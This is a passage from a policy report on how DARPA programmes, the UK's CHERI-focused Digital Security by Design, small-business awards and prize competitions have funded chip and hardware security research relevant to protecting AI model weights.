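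When AFCEA described SHIELD, DARPA was still looking for organisations to adopt it. A large defence contractor and the planners of a major new military system were considering it for tracking parts, and some semiconductor companies were discussing licences. DARPA has since marked the programme complete. Public sources don't show that any of these prospects led to regular use.

Bernstein and colleagues, who were promoting a product, cite an estimate that counterfeiting costs American chipmakers $7.5 billion a year in revenue. Even a loss that large, when shared among many companies, does not mean that any one of them will change its production line.

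In AI data centres, a dielet on the accelerator itself would add little, because leading accelerators already contain attestation keys. It could be more useful on the cheaper components around them, such as memory modules and power controllers, which often have no secure identity. A buyer would still need to check that it trusted the manufacturer, since a dielet can prove only where a part came from.

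### SSITH and AISS: security in the design

DARPA launched SSITH in 2017 to make processors that resist software attacks. Programmers normally patch a security flaw in software, and attackers then look for the next one. SSITH instead aimed to use hardware to block seven classes of weakness: errors in permissions, memory buffers, resource management, arithmetic and cryptography, plus information leaks and malicious code injection.

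The teams chose very different methods. The University of Michigan, which received $3.6 million, built a processor called Morpheus that keeps scrambling information an attacker would need, so that whatever the attacker learns soon goes out of date. Other work used CHERI, a design that limits which parts of memory each piece of a program can reach. DARPA later let outside hackers attack SSITH processors in a bug bounty called FETT. CHERI has come closest to commercial use, but it also had other sponsors, including the British government, so only part of the credit belongs to SSITH.

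These defences would suit the general-purpose processors in an AI data centre better than the accelerators. The server's main processor and the baseboard management controller both run large amounts of ordinary software, and a flaw in either could let an attacker reach the model weights.

Secure designs are expensive, however, and few companies employ people who can produce them. DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) programme tried to automate the task with design software. Its first manager, Serge Leef, told AFCEA that he wanted security in chips to be "as common as fluoride in water". He had specialised in design software before he joined the agency.

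With the planned tools, a company would specify what its chip had to do and how secure it had to be. The software would then add a separate security section and generate the rest of the design around it. Leef estimated that there were two or three dozen ways to make a chip more secure, but using all of them could make it larger and slower and increase its power use. The tools were supposed to show these effects so that designers of a cheap sensor and of a missile could make different choices. DARPA planned a four-year programme as part of a five-year, $1.5 billion effort to renew the American electronics industry. AISS's share cannot be worked out from that total.

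In 2020 DARPA chose two teams for AISS, one led by Northrop Grumman and the other by Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip design software. Synopsys gave AISS a better route to users than SHIELD had, because chipmakers already buy its tools and could receive new security features in an update. But it is not publicly clear which AISS features reached commercial products, or whether any AI accelerator uses them. Automation would make the design software a more valuable target, because an attacker who altered it could weaken the security of every chip designed with it.

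### Why working technology may find no user

The uncertainty about adoption extends well beyond DARPA's chip programmes. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It could not reliably establish how many had passed their results on to users, because DARPA defined and recorded this transition inconsistently. Some certainly had. But DARPA's famous successes, such as the network that grew into the internet, do not show how often its programmes succeed in general, and in 2015 the agency lacked the records to work that out.

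The auditors then took a random sample of ten programmes and looked for what had helped them succeed. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were usually visible when a programme began. Defense One's *GAO* (2015), a news report on the audit, adds that researchers in successful cases worked with the organisations that would take over the technology.

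Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed, but the chip programmes fit the pattern. DARPA's sustained interest in them let specialists move from one project to the next. The USC Information Sciences Institute, for example, worked on TAG, IRIS and TIC, and on several other projects about tampering. Demand was weaker. SHIELD had built a working device but was still looking for its first committed customer.

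Part of the explanation is how DARPA chose to use its managers' time. GAO found that the agency prioritised radical new technology over transition, the work of bringing research into use. It left transition to individual managers, gave them little training for it, and did not regularly examine their plans at programme reviews. Apart from compulsory schemes for small businesses, it mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's transition programmes. DARPA said it could not easily meet their requirements in the three to five years its own programmes usually last.

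Weapons schedules also make it harder to get DARPA's chips into use. Bernstein's presentation quotes a report to the defence secretary that contrasts 15-year weapons programmes with technologies that last 18 months. A programme manager may finish a promising chip years before the next weapon is ready to include it, and leave DARPA in the meantime. AI companies replace their accelerators much more often, so they would have more chances to adopt a new security feature, but they would also be quicker to reject one that arrived late or slowed the chip.

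GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its existing reviews, train managers more thoroughly and publish more technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon carried out none of these recommendations. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each programme, that a dedicated office had been helping managers since 2013, and that tailored training suited managers who would stay only a short time. By 2018 DARPA had moved this support into the director's own staff. DARPA's practice may have improved since then, but the audit does not show whether it has.

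There is also a reasonable case for DARPA's priorities. If the agency judged managers mainly by adoption, they would have an incentive to choose low-risk projects that a company might have funded anyway. A programme can also be useful without leading to a product, for example by showing that an idea doesn't work. AI hardware security, though, often lacks devices that data centres can install, and a prototype that is never deployed doesn't protect any model weights. A funder using the DARPA model for a tamper-responsive enclosure should involve a chipmaker or cloud company from the first phase and test the enclosure on that company's hardware.

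### BORDEAUX: research behind closed doors

In March 2026 DARPA invited proposals for BORDEAUX, a programme on the cybersecurity of AI that covers vulnerabilities in AI hardware as well as in models. Almost everything else about it is secret. *DARPA’s BORDEAUX Program to Advance Cyber Security Performance in Artificial Intelligence*, by Apadula, summarises what is public. Apadula's consultancy helps organisations apply for government funding, so he has an interest in presenting the programme as an opportunity.

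BORDEAUX has a three-month period for setting up security, followed by two 18-month technical phases. DARPA planned to make several awards, all as other transactions for prototypes, but did not announce a standard award size. It also asked applicants to estimate the cost of a further 12-month transition phase, which made them consider adoption before the research began, but it did not yet offer to pay for that phase.

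The technical details are in an addendum classified as top secret, with extra restrictions on who may see it. Applicants had 25 days from the announcement to submit the paperwork to request it, and full proposals were due on 15 May. An organisation without cleared staff and an approved building had no realistic chance of applying. This favours established defence contractors over universities and young AI security companies.

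Secrecy lets researchers study the methods that foreign intelligence services use, and record a weakness in a widely used accelerator without telling attackers about it. But outside experts can't check the results, and another funder may unknowingly pay for the same work. Unless the government finds a way to share fixes with AI companies as well as defence contractors, the commercial data centres that hold the most capable models will remain as vulnerable as before.

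### AI Forge: a programme run through a forum

Three months later, DARPA tried a far more open arrangement called AI Forge, which pays universities to work on AI problems important to national security. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI companies, also helped shape it. NSF argues that industry neglects many of these problems because they have no immediate commercial use.

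DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges that came from a group instead of a single manager. They resulted from a January 2026 meeting between eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Five challenges concern interpretability (ways to understand how a model reaches its decisions), five concern control of AI systems, and five concern their resistance to deliberate attack.

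None of the 15 is about securing chips or preventing the theft of model weights. The closest is about creating a verifiable record of where each part of an AI system came from, using methods such as cryptographic signatures and reproducible training processes. This would help a user detect tampering with a model or its software, but it would not reveal a hidden circuit in the accelerator.

The new feature is a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies, run by the nonprofit Riverside Research. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, a university first submits an abstract of up to five pages. A governing council invites the best teams to present their ideas at a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, which has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the result to the council.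 In an ordinary DARPA programme, the agency chooses the teams and makes the awards itself.

Subcontracting could save time. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities whether they had ever completed a subcontracting agreement within 30 days of selection. It planned projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The organisers later capped total budgets in the first round at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not computing. They expect to invite new proposals and revise the challenges about every six months, so a team that loses or misses one round can soon try again.

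Universities responded eagerly, and DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its first request for information. By August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but there was still no public announcement of an award in November. By then the organisers had published nine challenges for the second round and added a fourth theme, AI assurance, which covers the evidence needed to justify trust in a system. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists all nine, and again none is specifically about hardware. AI Forge has therefore attracted applicants but has not yet shown that it can produce research faster than a normal programme.

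Involving AI companies from the start gives the research likely users, which GAO identified as a major advantage. It may also steer public money towards problems that suit those companies, whose staff can help define the challenges and review what universities offer. The organisers reduce the risk of private benefit by asking teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so competitors and outside researchers can use them.

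A similar forum could work for some hardware research, such as measuring how much confidential computing slows different models or writing open tools for attestation. It would suit tamper protection less well. National laboratories, which have some of the best equipment for attacking chips, cannot take part in AI Forge, and a designer may not want to publish every detail of a protective enclosure. Money and time would also be short. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the $1.5 million limit pays for six person-years. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, that would be enough to assess whether existing network cards could serve as guarantee processors, but not to design a new processor.

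## What have grants and matched industry funding achieved?

Most grant-makers pick the best applications, fund them and wait for results. They steer the work less than DARPA's managers, who choose a problem and keep directing the teams working on it. The strongest evidence that grants change what companies do comes from American awards to small firms, because economists could compare firms that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one. For chip security, the best-documented case is Digital Security by Design, a British programme that began with £70 million of public money in 2019. It produced a working secure processor, but no commercial chip had reached the market by the time the programme ended in 2025.

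### How grants and small-business awards work

A research council usually publishes a call and asks outside specialists to score the applications. A panel then ranks the applications and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Specialists can judge whether the science is sound, but they are less able to judge whether a chipmaker will use it.

Matched funding adds a commercial test, since a company that pays part of the cost presumably expects some benefit. For example, the UK government gave SCI Semiconductor, a young chip company, a defence grant worth 50% of its project's value. But a good team with no money of its own can't take part.

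The main American schemes for small firms are Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). Large federal agencies fund both by setting aside a small share of their budgets for outside research. A Phase I award pays for a short feasibility study, and a much larger Phase II award pays for a prototype. In Phase III the company has to find customers or other funding. STTR also requires the company to work with a university or another research institution. Awards are grants or contracts, depending on the agency.

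Agencies try to pick the stronger firms, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of these awards. Sabrina Howell avoided this problem in *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of SBIR awards from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received awards. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms should have been about equally promising, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the award.

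Howell found that a Phase I award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patenting and revenue. The Phase II award, worth about $1 million, had no such effect on venture capital. The first award probably helped because it let firms build and test something that investors could judge. These were energy companies. A chip company could test a design in simulation or on a reconfigurable chip for $150,000, but it would need more to manufacture a prototype.

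### Open and narrow topics

A funder also has to decide how precisely to describe what it wants. It could ask for a wire-mesh enclosure for an accelerator of a given size, or for any way to keep model weights secret from someone who has physical possession of the server.

The US Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR topic at the same time. Conventional topics specified a technology, while open topics, introduced in 2018, let companies propose anything the Air Force might find useful. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues (2021) compared firms that narrowly won awards with firms that narrowly lost. An open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points, and its chance of a later military contract outside SBIR by about seven. Both increases were large, since most firms achieved neither.

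Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either outcome. It did make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards, which suggests that some companies specialised in winning them. The open topics attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, but this explained only part of the difference.

The result supports using open calls when the government doesn't know which solution will work, as with cooling a sealed accelerator. It is less relevant to problems that need a common answer, such as an attestation format, because data centres would be no better off if ten firms each invented their own. The first open awards were only about $50,000, enough to pay one researcher for ten weeks at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier. The study also measured investment and contracts, which are poor evidence that a product resists attack.

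### What CHERI does

Britain backed a single technology, CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), instead of leaving the topic open. CHERI is a memory-protection design that also featured in DARPA's SSITH programme.

Programs find their data with pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory. An ordinary pointer records where a piece of data starts but not where it ends. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and an attacker sends 100. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 36 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next. If that includes the location of the program's next instruction, the attacker can take control. Programs in C and C++, two of the most widely used languages, are especially prone to such errors.

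CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability", which holds the location, the limits of the memory it covers and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The processor checks these each time the program uses the capability, so it would block a write to the 65th byte. A hidden tag marks each genuine capability. If an attacker overwrites one with ordinary data, the tag disappears and the program can no longer use it to access memory. A program can pass on a capability with narrower limits but can never widen them. The extra information doubles the size of each pointer on a 64-bit machine.

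The same mechanism can divide a program into compartments. On an AI server, the code that reads users' requests could run without any capability for the memory that holds the model weights. A flaw in that code would then not be enough for an attacker to steal the weights. This protection covers only memory that a CHERI processor controls.

Cambridge researchers developed CHERI with SRI International, the American institute that also worked on SHIELD. DARPA has supported the Cambridge team since 2010. Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most of the world's phones, began working with them in 2014. Researchers had been working on CHERI for almost ten years by the time Britain launched its programme.

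UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says in *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* that about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities are memory errors. In one place it says CHERI would stop all of these errors, and in another it says 70% to 100%, depending on the software. The wider range implies that CHERI would stop roughly 50% to 70% of all reported vulnerabilities.

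That would be a remarkable result for one change to a processor. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* claims that CHERI blocks up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks, but this doesn't follow from a result about vulnerabilities, because an attacker who bribes an employee or steals a password doesn't need a memory error.

### Why the market had not built it

Companies had known about memory errors for decades. A chipmaker had little reason to build a CHERI processor while no software could use it, and software companies had little reason to adapt their programs for a processor that didn't exist. Few customers asked for either. Digital Security by Design was supposed to break this deadlock by paying for the processor, the software and some early users at about the same time.

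| Work | Public money | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype processor and board, called Morello | £37.5 million | Arm, with Cambridge and Edinburgh universities |
| Demonstrations by businesses | £11.8 million | Six projects, in fields such as online retail, energy and cars |
| Academic research | £9.6 million | Nine projects |
| Software | £8.2 million | Ten small projects and ten larger ones |
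| Social science on adoption | £3.6 million | Four universities |
| Help for companies to try the boards | £1.8 million | 51 businesses |

Just over half of this money went to one prototype board. The software projects needed a real server-class processor to work on, and few companies can design one, so a conventional competition with dozens of small grants could not have produced it. Arm finished the board in 2022, despite the pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage.

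Morello worked, and companies that tried it reported that it caught memory errors they had missed on other machines. However, one team found that its existing engineering processes and standards were incompatible with CHERI. Another funded project discovered a security flaw in Supermicro servers, and Supermicro then issued a patch. This discovery is the programme's clearest direct benefit to the kind of equipment found in data centres, and it came from university research alongside the main effort.

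### What counts as matched funding

The government expected industry to contribute at least £117 million. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, puts private co-investment at just over £238 million, or £3.40 for every pound of the original public budget, but this total combines very different kinds of spending.

| Kind of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
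| Pledged | £4.4 million | Spending that companies promised in their grant agreements |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello |
| Aligned | Nearly £132 million | Companies' separate work on related technology |
| Follow-on | £190 million (forecast, not in the total) | Future spending to bring the results to market |

Only the pledged money is matched funding in the ordinary sense, and it amounts to about 6p per public pound, though Arm's spending did contribute to the programme's central project. The pledged and accompanying money together comes to about £107 million, £10 million short of the target. The programme passed the target only because UKRI also counted aligned investment.

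Aligned money came from 13 sources, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. UKRI requires the public programme to have helped prompt this spending, but the company need not have received a grant or promised anything. Because the details were confidential, RSM had to assume that some of the money was private. The overall total includes an estimated value for the time people spent trying out Morello boards, which UKRI calculated by multiplying 540 months of work by a typical software developer's pay.

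The total could also be too low, since some companies known to have invested would not disclose how much. UKRI now reports £270 million in recognised industry co-investment, and says it added £13.5 million to its own £70 million during the programme.

Other parts of government contributed a further £30 million, against a target of £6 million. RSM reasonably treats this as a sign of official confidence, but it is also an extra cost to taxpayers.

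The longer-term goal was £800 million of private research spending by 2027. Even if companies spend all of the £190 million they have forecast, the total will reach only about £429 million.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Measuring additionality requires estimating what would have happened without the public money, and RSM had no good way to do this. RSM and UKRI agreed at the start that a comparison group was not feasible, because there were too few projects and rejected applicants would probably have done something quite different.

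RSM instead used contribution analysis. It set out the steps by which the money was supposed to lead to secure products, then looked for evidence that each step had happened and that the programme had helped. It drew on project records, a survey, publication data and interviews. In the final round it interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had received awards and only two were outside experts.

People who have built their research on CHERI, and may want more funding for it, have a reason to describe the programme favourably. Even so, some doubted that the CHERI community would survive without large companies, and others reported that Arm had postponed its plans for the technology. RSM also published the targets the programme missed. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of what people built with the money, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done without it.

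RSM's other reason for having no comparison group was that, according to its early interviews, the industry would not have produced such hardware by itself. An evaluation needs to test that claim, and later events cast some doubt on it. Microsoft adapted CHERI to very small processors, and the chip designer Codasip announced the first commercial CHERI processor design in 2023, both without a grant from the programme. Codasip acted at a customer's request.

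However, neither company was completely independent of the programme. Microsoft was one of its industrial partners, and Codasip worked with the Cambridge team on a common specification. Digital Security by Design probably made CHERI available sooner and to more people, but some of the later work would probably have happened without it.

The case that public funding produced something that would not have happened otherwise is strongest for the Morello processor. Arm had worked with Cambridge for five years without building such a processor, and it had little commercial reason to pay for one alone. The case is weakest for the aligned investment, because Microsoft and Google were already spending heavily to fix memory errors in their own products.

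The return on public money depends heavily on how much of each kind of spending was additional, meaning it would not have happened without the programme. If all of the pledged and accompanying money and a quarter of the aligned money were additional, the programme brought in about £140 million, or £2 for each pound of the original budget. If only half of the accompanying money and none of the aligned money were additional, it brought in about 80p per pound. The evaluation provides no basis for choosing between these estimates.

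### Jobs, papers and companies

The employment figures have the same weakness. UKRI recorded 405 new jobs from the programme, four times the target. RSM multiplied this by £73,118, the average value that a worker adds in a very small cybersecurity firm, to estimate an economic benefit of £29.6 million. But RSM acknowledged that it was unclear how many of the jobs would not have existed without the programme. Security engineers are scarce, so many of those hired would probably have found similar work elsewhere.

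Researchers on the funded projects produced 209 publications, which other papers had cited 3,849 times. Essex University accounted for 12.5% of the publications and Cambridge, where CHERI began, for only 1.9%. RSM suggests that Cambridge had published much of its work before the programme started and that the data may have missed some papers. The programme supported a lot of research, but the publication count is weak evidence of how much that research advanced CHERI.

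The programme also claims to have beaten its training target of 30 research degrees (PhDs and MPhils), with 54 degrees. These were 23 PhDs and 31 master's degrees, so the margin depends on how many of the master's students did substantial research.

UKRI wanted 200 companies to evaluate Morello positively, and it almost certainly missed this target because too few companies took part. Its finding that 80% of respondents rated the board positively comes from a survey of 14. Six were businesses, all of which had received money from the programme.

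The Technology Access Programme, which supplied boards and support to 51 businesses, could have provided a better test. UKRI could have kept a list of the companies it narrowly rejected, then asked them and the participants two years later whether they were using CHERI. With so few companies, the result would have been imprecise, but more informative than asking only the participants. A new programme can collect such a list cheaply if it plans to do so before selecting participants.

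### From phones to small chips

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design. If a major operating system had then supported it, hundreds of millions of people might have received the protection with their next phone.

By 2025 RSM judged this unlikely in the medium term. Someone would have to adapt a vast amount of existing software, and no large supplier of phones or software had asked for the change. CHERI would also compete for space on the chip with features that customers wanted. Arm remained interested but was not actively bringing CHERI to market.

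UKRI's evidence is that moving a program to CHERI usually means changing less than 2% of its code, and sometimes less than 0.1%. One small university team adapted more than 150 million lines. But for a system of 50 million lines, those rates still imply changing between 50,000 and a million lines, then testing the changes on every device that uses them. A phone maker would bear that cost, though much of the benefit would go to its customers.

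Microsoft's work offered an easier way to adopt CHERI. In September 2022 the company published CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside machines such as industrial sensors and medical devices. CHERIoT used RISC-V, a processor standard that anyone may use without paying for a licence. A microcontroller typically runs one fairly small program, so a single manufacturer can adapt all the software the device needs.

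UKRI changed its plan and paid the British non-profit lowRISC to make CHERIoT test boards, one of which went on sale for about £340. It gave these to the last group of companies in the access programme in place of the much more expensive Morello. This flexibility is one of the programme's best features, because if UKRI had committed all its money to the original plan, it might have ended with an excellent prototype that nobody was likely to buy.

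The change also narrowed the benefit, because microcontrollers don't run AI models in data centres. CHERI could still protect the small processors that manage servers there and check their firmware. But the larger processors that handle users' requests and move model weights would need something closer to Morello, the part of the plan that stalled.

### CHERI since 2025

In July 2025, Codasip, SCI Semiconductor and Secqai were expected to release CHERI chips by early 2026. SCI, founded in 2023 to sell CHERIoT processors, now seems close to a real market. According to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026), it raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production of its ICENI chip, and investors had wanted to put in more. Yet two months later, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI range. There is no clear public evidence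 that any CHERI chip is in large-scale use yet.

SCI also shows that private demand can be hard to separate from public support. The lead investor in its £5 million round manages money for the Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II, which the state-owned British Business Bank finances. SCI has won the defence grant mentioned earlier and two of the government contracts that followed Digital Security by Design.

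Those contracts are worth up to £21 million. Almost £15 million goes to three companies that are building or improving processors: SCI, lowRISC and the chipmaker EnSilica. LowRISC's project matters most for AI hardware. The company is preparing a processor that can run Linux, and plans to include it in future versions of OpenTitan, an open design for the kind of security chip that can act as a server's root of trust. The other £6.1 million pays for five software projects.

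The government made these awards through contracts rather than ordinary grants. Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation*, the rules for the processor competition, required companies to claim payment against defined milestones. The first stage could cost up to £1.5 million and had to finish by March 2026. The second could cost up to £3.5 million and runs until March 2028, with a break clause between the two stages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Contracts for Innovation* adds that each project had to be able to deliver something useful by March 2026 in case the funding stopped then.

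The government is also looking for buyers through a managed deployment programme, in which the consultancy PA Consulting brings together chipmakers, equipment manufacturers, regulators and organisations that would use the finished products. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) reports that, to choose the first projects, PA examined seven sectors and 25 high-risk systems, then shortlisted six possible uses. More than 30 organisations took part, and PA collected 15 letters of support.

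Four projects were due to begin in April 2026:

- a device that stops data leaking between a secure workstation and its display
- a module that protects equipment relying on satellite positioning and timing
- controllers that adjust electricity use in homes and businesses
- a unit that monitors and controls local power networks

Each is supposed to reach TRL 8 (a complete system that has passed its tests), and the programme runs until March 2030. A letter of support doesn't commit anyone to buy, so orders will be a much better measure of success.

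PA's early experience supports GAO's finding at DARPA that demand matters. Ravishankar reports that companies move fastest when they have a date to aim for, such as a planned replacement of equipment or a new regulation, and that suppliers invest more readily when several buyers want the same thing. AI data centres would offer many such dates, but none of the four projects is for a data centre.

The next grant is for a CHERI Innovation and Knowledge Centre worth £7.7 million. UKRI accepted applications until 17 September (UKRI, 2026). The centre will help companies turn research into products, but UKRI excludes research on any other approach to memory safety. Concentrating on one technology makes sense because chipmakers and software companies have to choose the same one for it to be useful. However, the government could continue to support CHERI after a better option appears.

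One alternative is to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent most memory errors without special hardware. Ravishankar argues that too much old code is in use for this to work. That argument is becoming weaker as AI takes over more programming. But AI also makes it easier to adapt programs to CHERI, which can protect code that nobody has yet rewritten. The two approaches may therefore complement each other, and a funder would learn more by paying for a direct comparison on the same software than by ruling one out.

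Britain's original £70 million, the £30 million from other departments, the later contracts and the new centre add up to nearly £130 million. That would be good value if CHERI became standard in critical equipment. Sixteen years after DARPA began funding the research, the British money has so far paid for a convincing demonstration, a group of skilled people and a few companies with products close to market.

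### The Hardware Security R&D Programme

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, extends this support to AI with a new £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme to help companies deploy AI hardware securely. The programme is meant to bring government, industry and universities together and close the gap between research and commercial products. Memory security is the only technical area the government names when describing the programme, and elsewhere in the plan it presents CHERI as a particular British strength.

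This is the British funding most directly aimed at AI hardware and supply-chain security research, but it amounts to less than 2% of the £1.1 billion in the plan and about an eighth of the £150 million the government has promised to spend on new AI chips through an advance market commitment. The AI Security Institute's grants, covered later, are mainly for other kinds of research.

The £18 million is also less than half of what Arm received for Morello, so it could not pay for another large processor without a lot of industry money, but it could pay for several smaller projects. At $250,000 for a year of one researcher's time, it would buy more than 80 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that their four research projects on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would take about 40 to 90 person-years. Manufacturing and testing would cost extra.

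By late 2026 there was no clear public sign of a call for proposals or an award, so the programme's scope is still uncertain. If most of the money goes to CHERI, it will do little for the accelerator itself or for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

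## When do prizes and bug bounties work?

A prize competition pays whoever achieves a stated goal, and a bug bounty pays outside researchers for each valid security flaw they report. Both work best when many people can afford to try and the sponsor can cheaply check who has succeeded. DARPA's 2020 bug bounty and its AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025 suggest that security software often meets these conditions. Chips meet them mainly while a design is still running on test equipment, because a manufactured prototype can cost more than the prize.

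### Two American prize laws

Any US federal agency can hold a contest under *Prize competitions*, section 3719 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Defense Department can also award prizes under its own law, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, section 4025 of title 10.

| | 15 U.S.C. 3719 | 10 U.S.C. 4025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Cash or non-cash prizes | Cash, procurement contracts or other agreements |
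| Who can win | For cash prizes, US-based companies, citizens and permanent residents | The law sets no nationality rule |
| Extra approval | The agency head, for more than $1 million in cash | The under secretary for research and engineering, for more than $2 million in cash or $20 million in total value |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days before offering more than $50 million | Within 15 days after awarding a contract worth more than $20 million |
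| Rights to the invention | The entrant keeps them unless it agrees otherwise in writing | The law does not say |

The defence law suits hardware better because the prize can be a contract. A contest under the law counts as a competitive procedure, so the department can place an order with the winner without a second competition. Congress doubled the law's approval limits in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

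The general law offers entrants more protection. An agency can't announce a contest until it has the whole purse, or a written commitment from another funder, so entrants know the prize is funded. They also keep their inventions. If the agency wants to use the winning design, it has to negotiate a licence, and it will get better terms before it awards the prize than afterwards. However, the nationality rule prevents some useful entrants, such as the British company SCI Semiconductor, from winning the cash.

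### Designing a contest

A prize organiser has to set a goal specific enough that each entry clearly passes or fails. "A secure enclosure" is too vague. A laboratory can test "an enclosure that keeps a 1,000-watt chip below 85°C and erases its key before a drill reaches the circuit board", though this goal covers only one kind of attack.

The organiser also needs someone to do the testing. Under the general law, judges may not have a financial interest in an entrant or work for one. Eligible judges could be hard to find in chip security, where many of the people who know how to open a sealed device work for the companies likely to enter.

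A prize need not be large, or even cash. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a survey for the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes a $20,000 contest for software that reviews licence agreements. The contest gave the government's purchasing agency three solutions it could license. In a contest to improve specialised chips, the Air Force Research Laboratory offered no cash but gave the chosen teams access to design tools worth $10 million per licence. A small chip company may find that access more useful than a cheque.

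A sponsor can also pay in stages. The US health department split one $75,000 prize into $35,000 up front and $40,000 after a successful pilot. Winners of the Army's xTECH contests could go straight to a second-phase contract under SBIR, the small-business scheme.

If nobody succeeds, the sponsor keeps the prize money. DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a set course, and no entrant finished. It held the race again a year later with a $2 million prize, and five teams finished.

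### When is it worth entering?

A team that cares only about the prize money should enter if

chance of winning × purse ≥ cost of entering

Suppose the prize is $10 million and each team must spend $2 million to compete. Five equally good teams would each have a one in five chance of winning, so their expected winnings would be $2 million each, just enough to break even. A sixth team would lower everyone's expected winnings below the cost of competing.

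This assumes that at least one team is sure to succeed. If each attempt has a one in four chance of working, the same purse supports only two teams, because each could expect about $2.2 million with two teams but $1.9 million with three. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%.

If a contest requires a chip prototype costing $20 million, a $10 million prize will attract nobody, because even a team certain to win would lose half its money. Attracting five equally matched teams would take a $100 million prize, because each would have only a one-in-five chance of winning.

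Early payments help teams that can't afford to risk the full cost of the work. In the $2 million example, the sponsor could give each of the five teams $1.5 million upfront and offer a final prize of $2.5 million. The total is still $10 million and the teams still break even on average, but each risks only $500,000. But the sponsor loses $7.5 million if no design works.

Teams may also enter in the hope of later sales. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, asked teams to build machines that could find and repair software flaws without human help. It gave seven finalists $750,000 each and offered a top prize of $2 million. The winning system, Mayhem, then led to an $8 million contract to prepare it for production and, in 2020, a $45 million contract to deploy it on military networks. Crawford and Wulkan put DARPA's total prize money at about $9 million, so the later contracts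 were worth almost six times the prize money.

### How much evidence is there that prizes work?

Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 federal competitions from 2010 to 2020 in the government's Challenge.gov archive, which is incomplete. The prize money totalled about $243 million, or 0.02% of federal spending on research and development, and averaged about $300,000 per competition. A single $100 million chip contest would have offered around 40% as much as all 814 combined.

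Agencies ran 235 competitions for software, the most common goal, and 202 for ideas, but only 77 for hardware or technology demonstrations. These counts don't measure how well the competitions worked, but they mean a funder planning a hardware contest has few examples to learn from.

Economists know much less about these contests than about small-business awards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found limited information on how well prizes encourage innovation. Crawford and Wulkan report good outcomes in four case studies, but they rely largely on what the sponsoring agencies said they had learned, and those agencies have a reason to call their own contests useful.

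The general prize law requires a report to Congress every two years explaining why each contest was preferable to a grant or contract and how it helped the agency. But it does not require agencies to estimate what would have happened without the prize. Prize organisers could use Howell's method to compare teams that just reached the final with teams that just missed it, though they would have to combine many contests to get enough teams.

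### FETT: paying hackers to attack a processor

DARPA's first bug bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), tested the secure processors from its SSITH programme between July and October 2020. The security company Synack supplied the hackers, and the research company Galois built the test platform.

The research teams put their designs on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips described earlier, in Amazon's cloud, so DARPA did not need to manufacture the processors first. Each emulated processor ran a full set of software, including programs with flaws that an attacker could exploit on an ordinary processor. The hackers connected over the internet and tried to get past the new protections. They could also write their own flawed programs.

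According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours testing more than 980 emulated copies of the SSITH teams' processor designs. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high-severity.

Most of the reports involved programs that the hackers had supplied themselves, so the processors seem to have handled DARPA's own examples fairly well. Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware met the firmware and operating system. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes one hacker who got into the firmware that monitored security and stole Linux's password authentication manager from a protected area. AI servers could have the same weakness, since attestation also depends on hardware and firmware working together.

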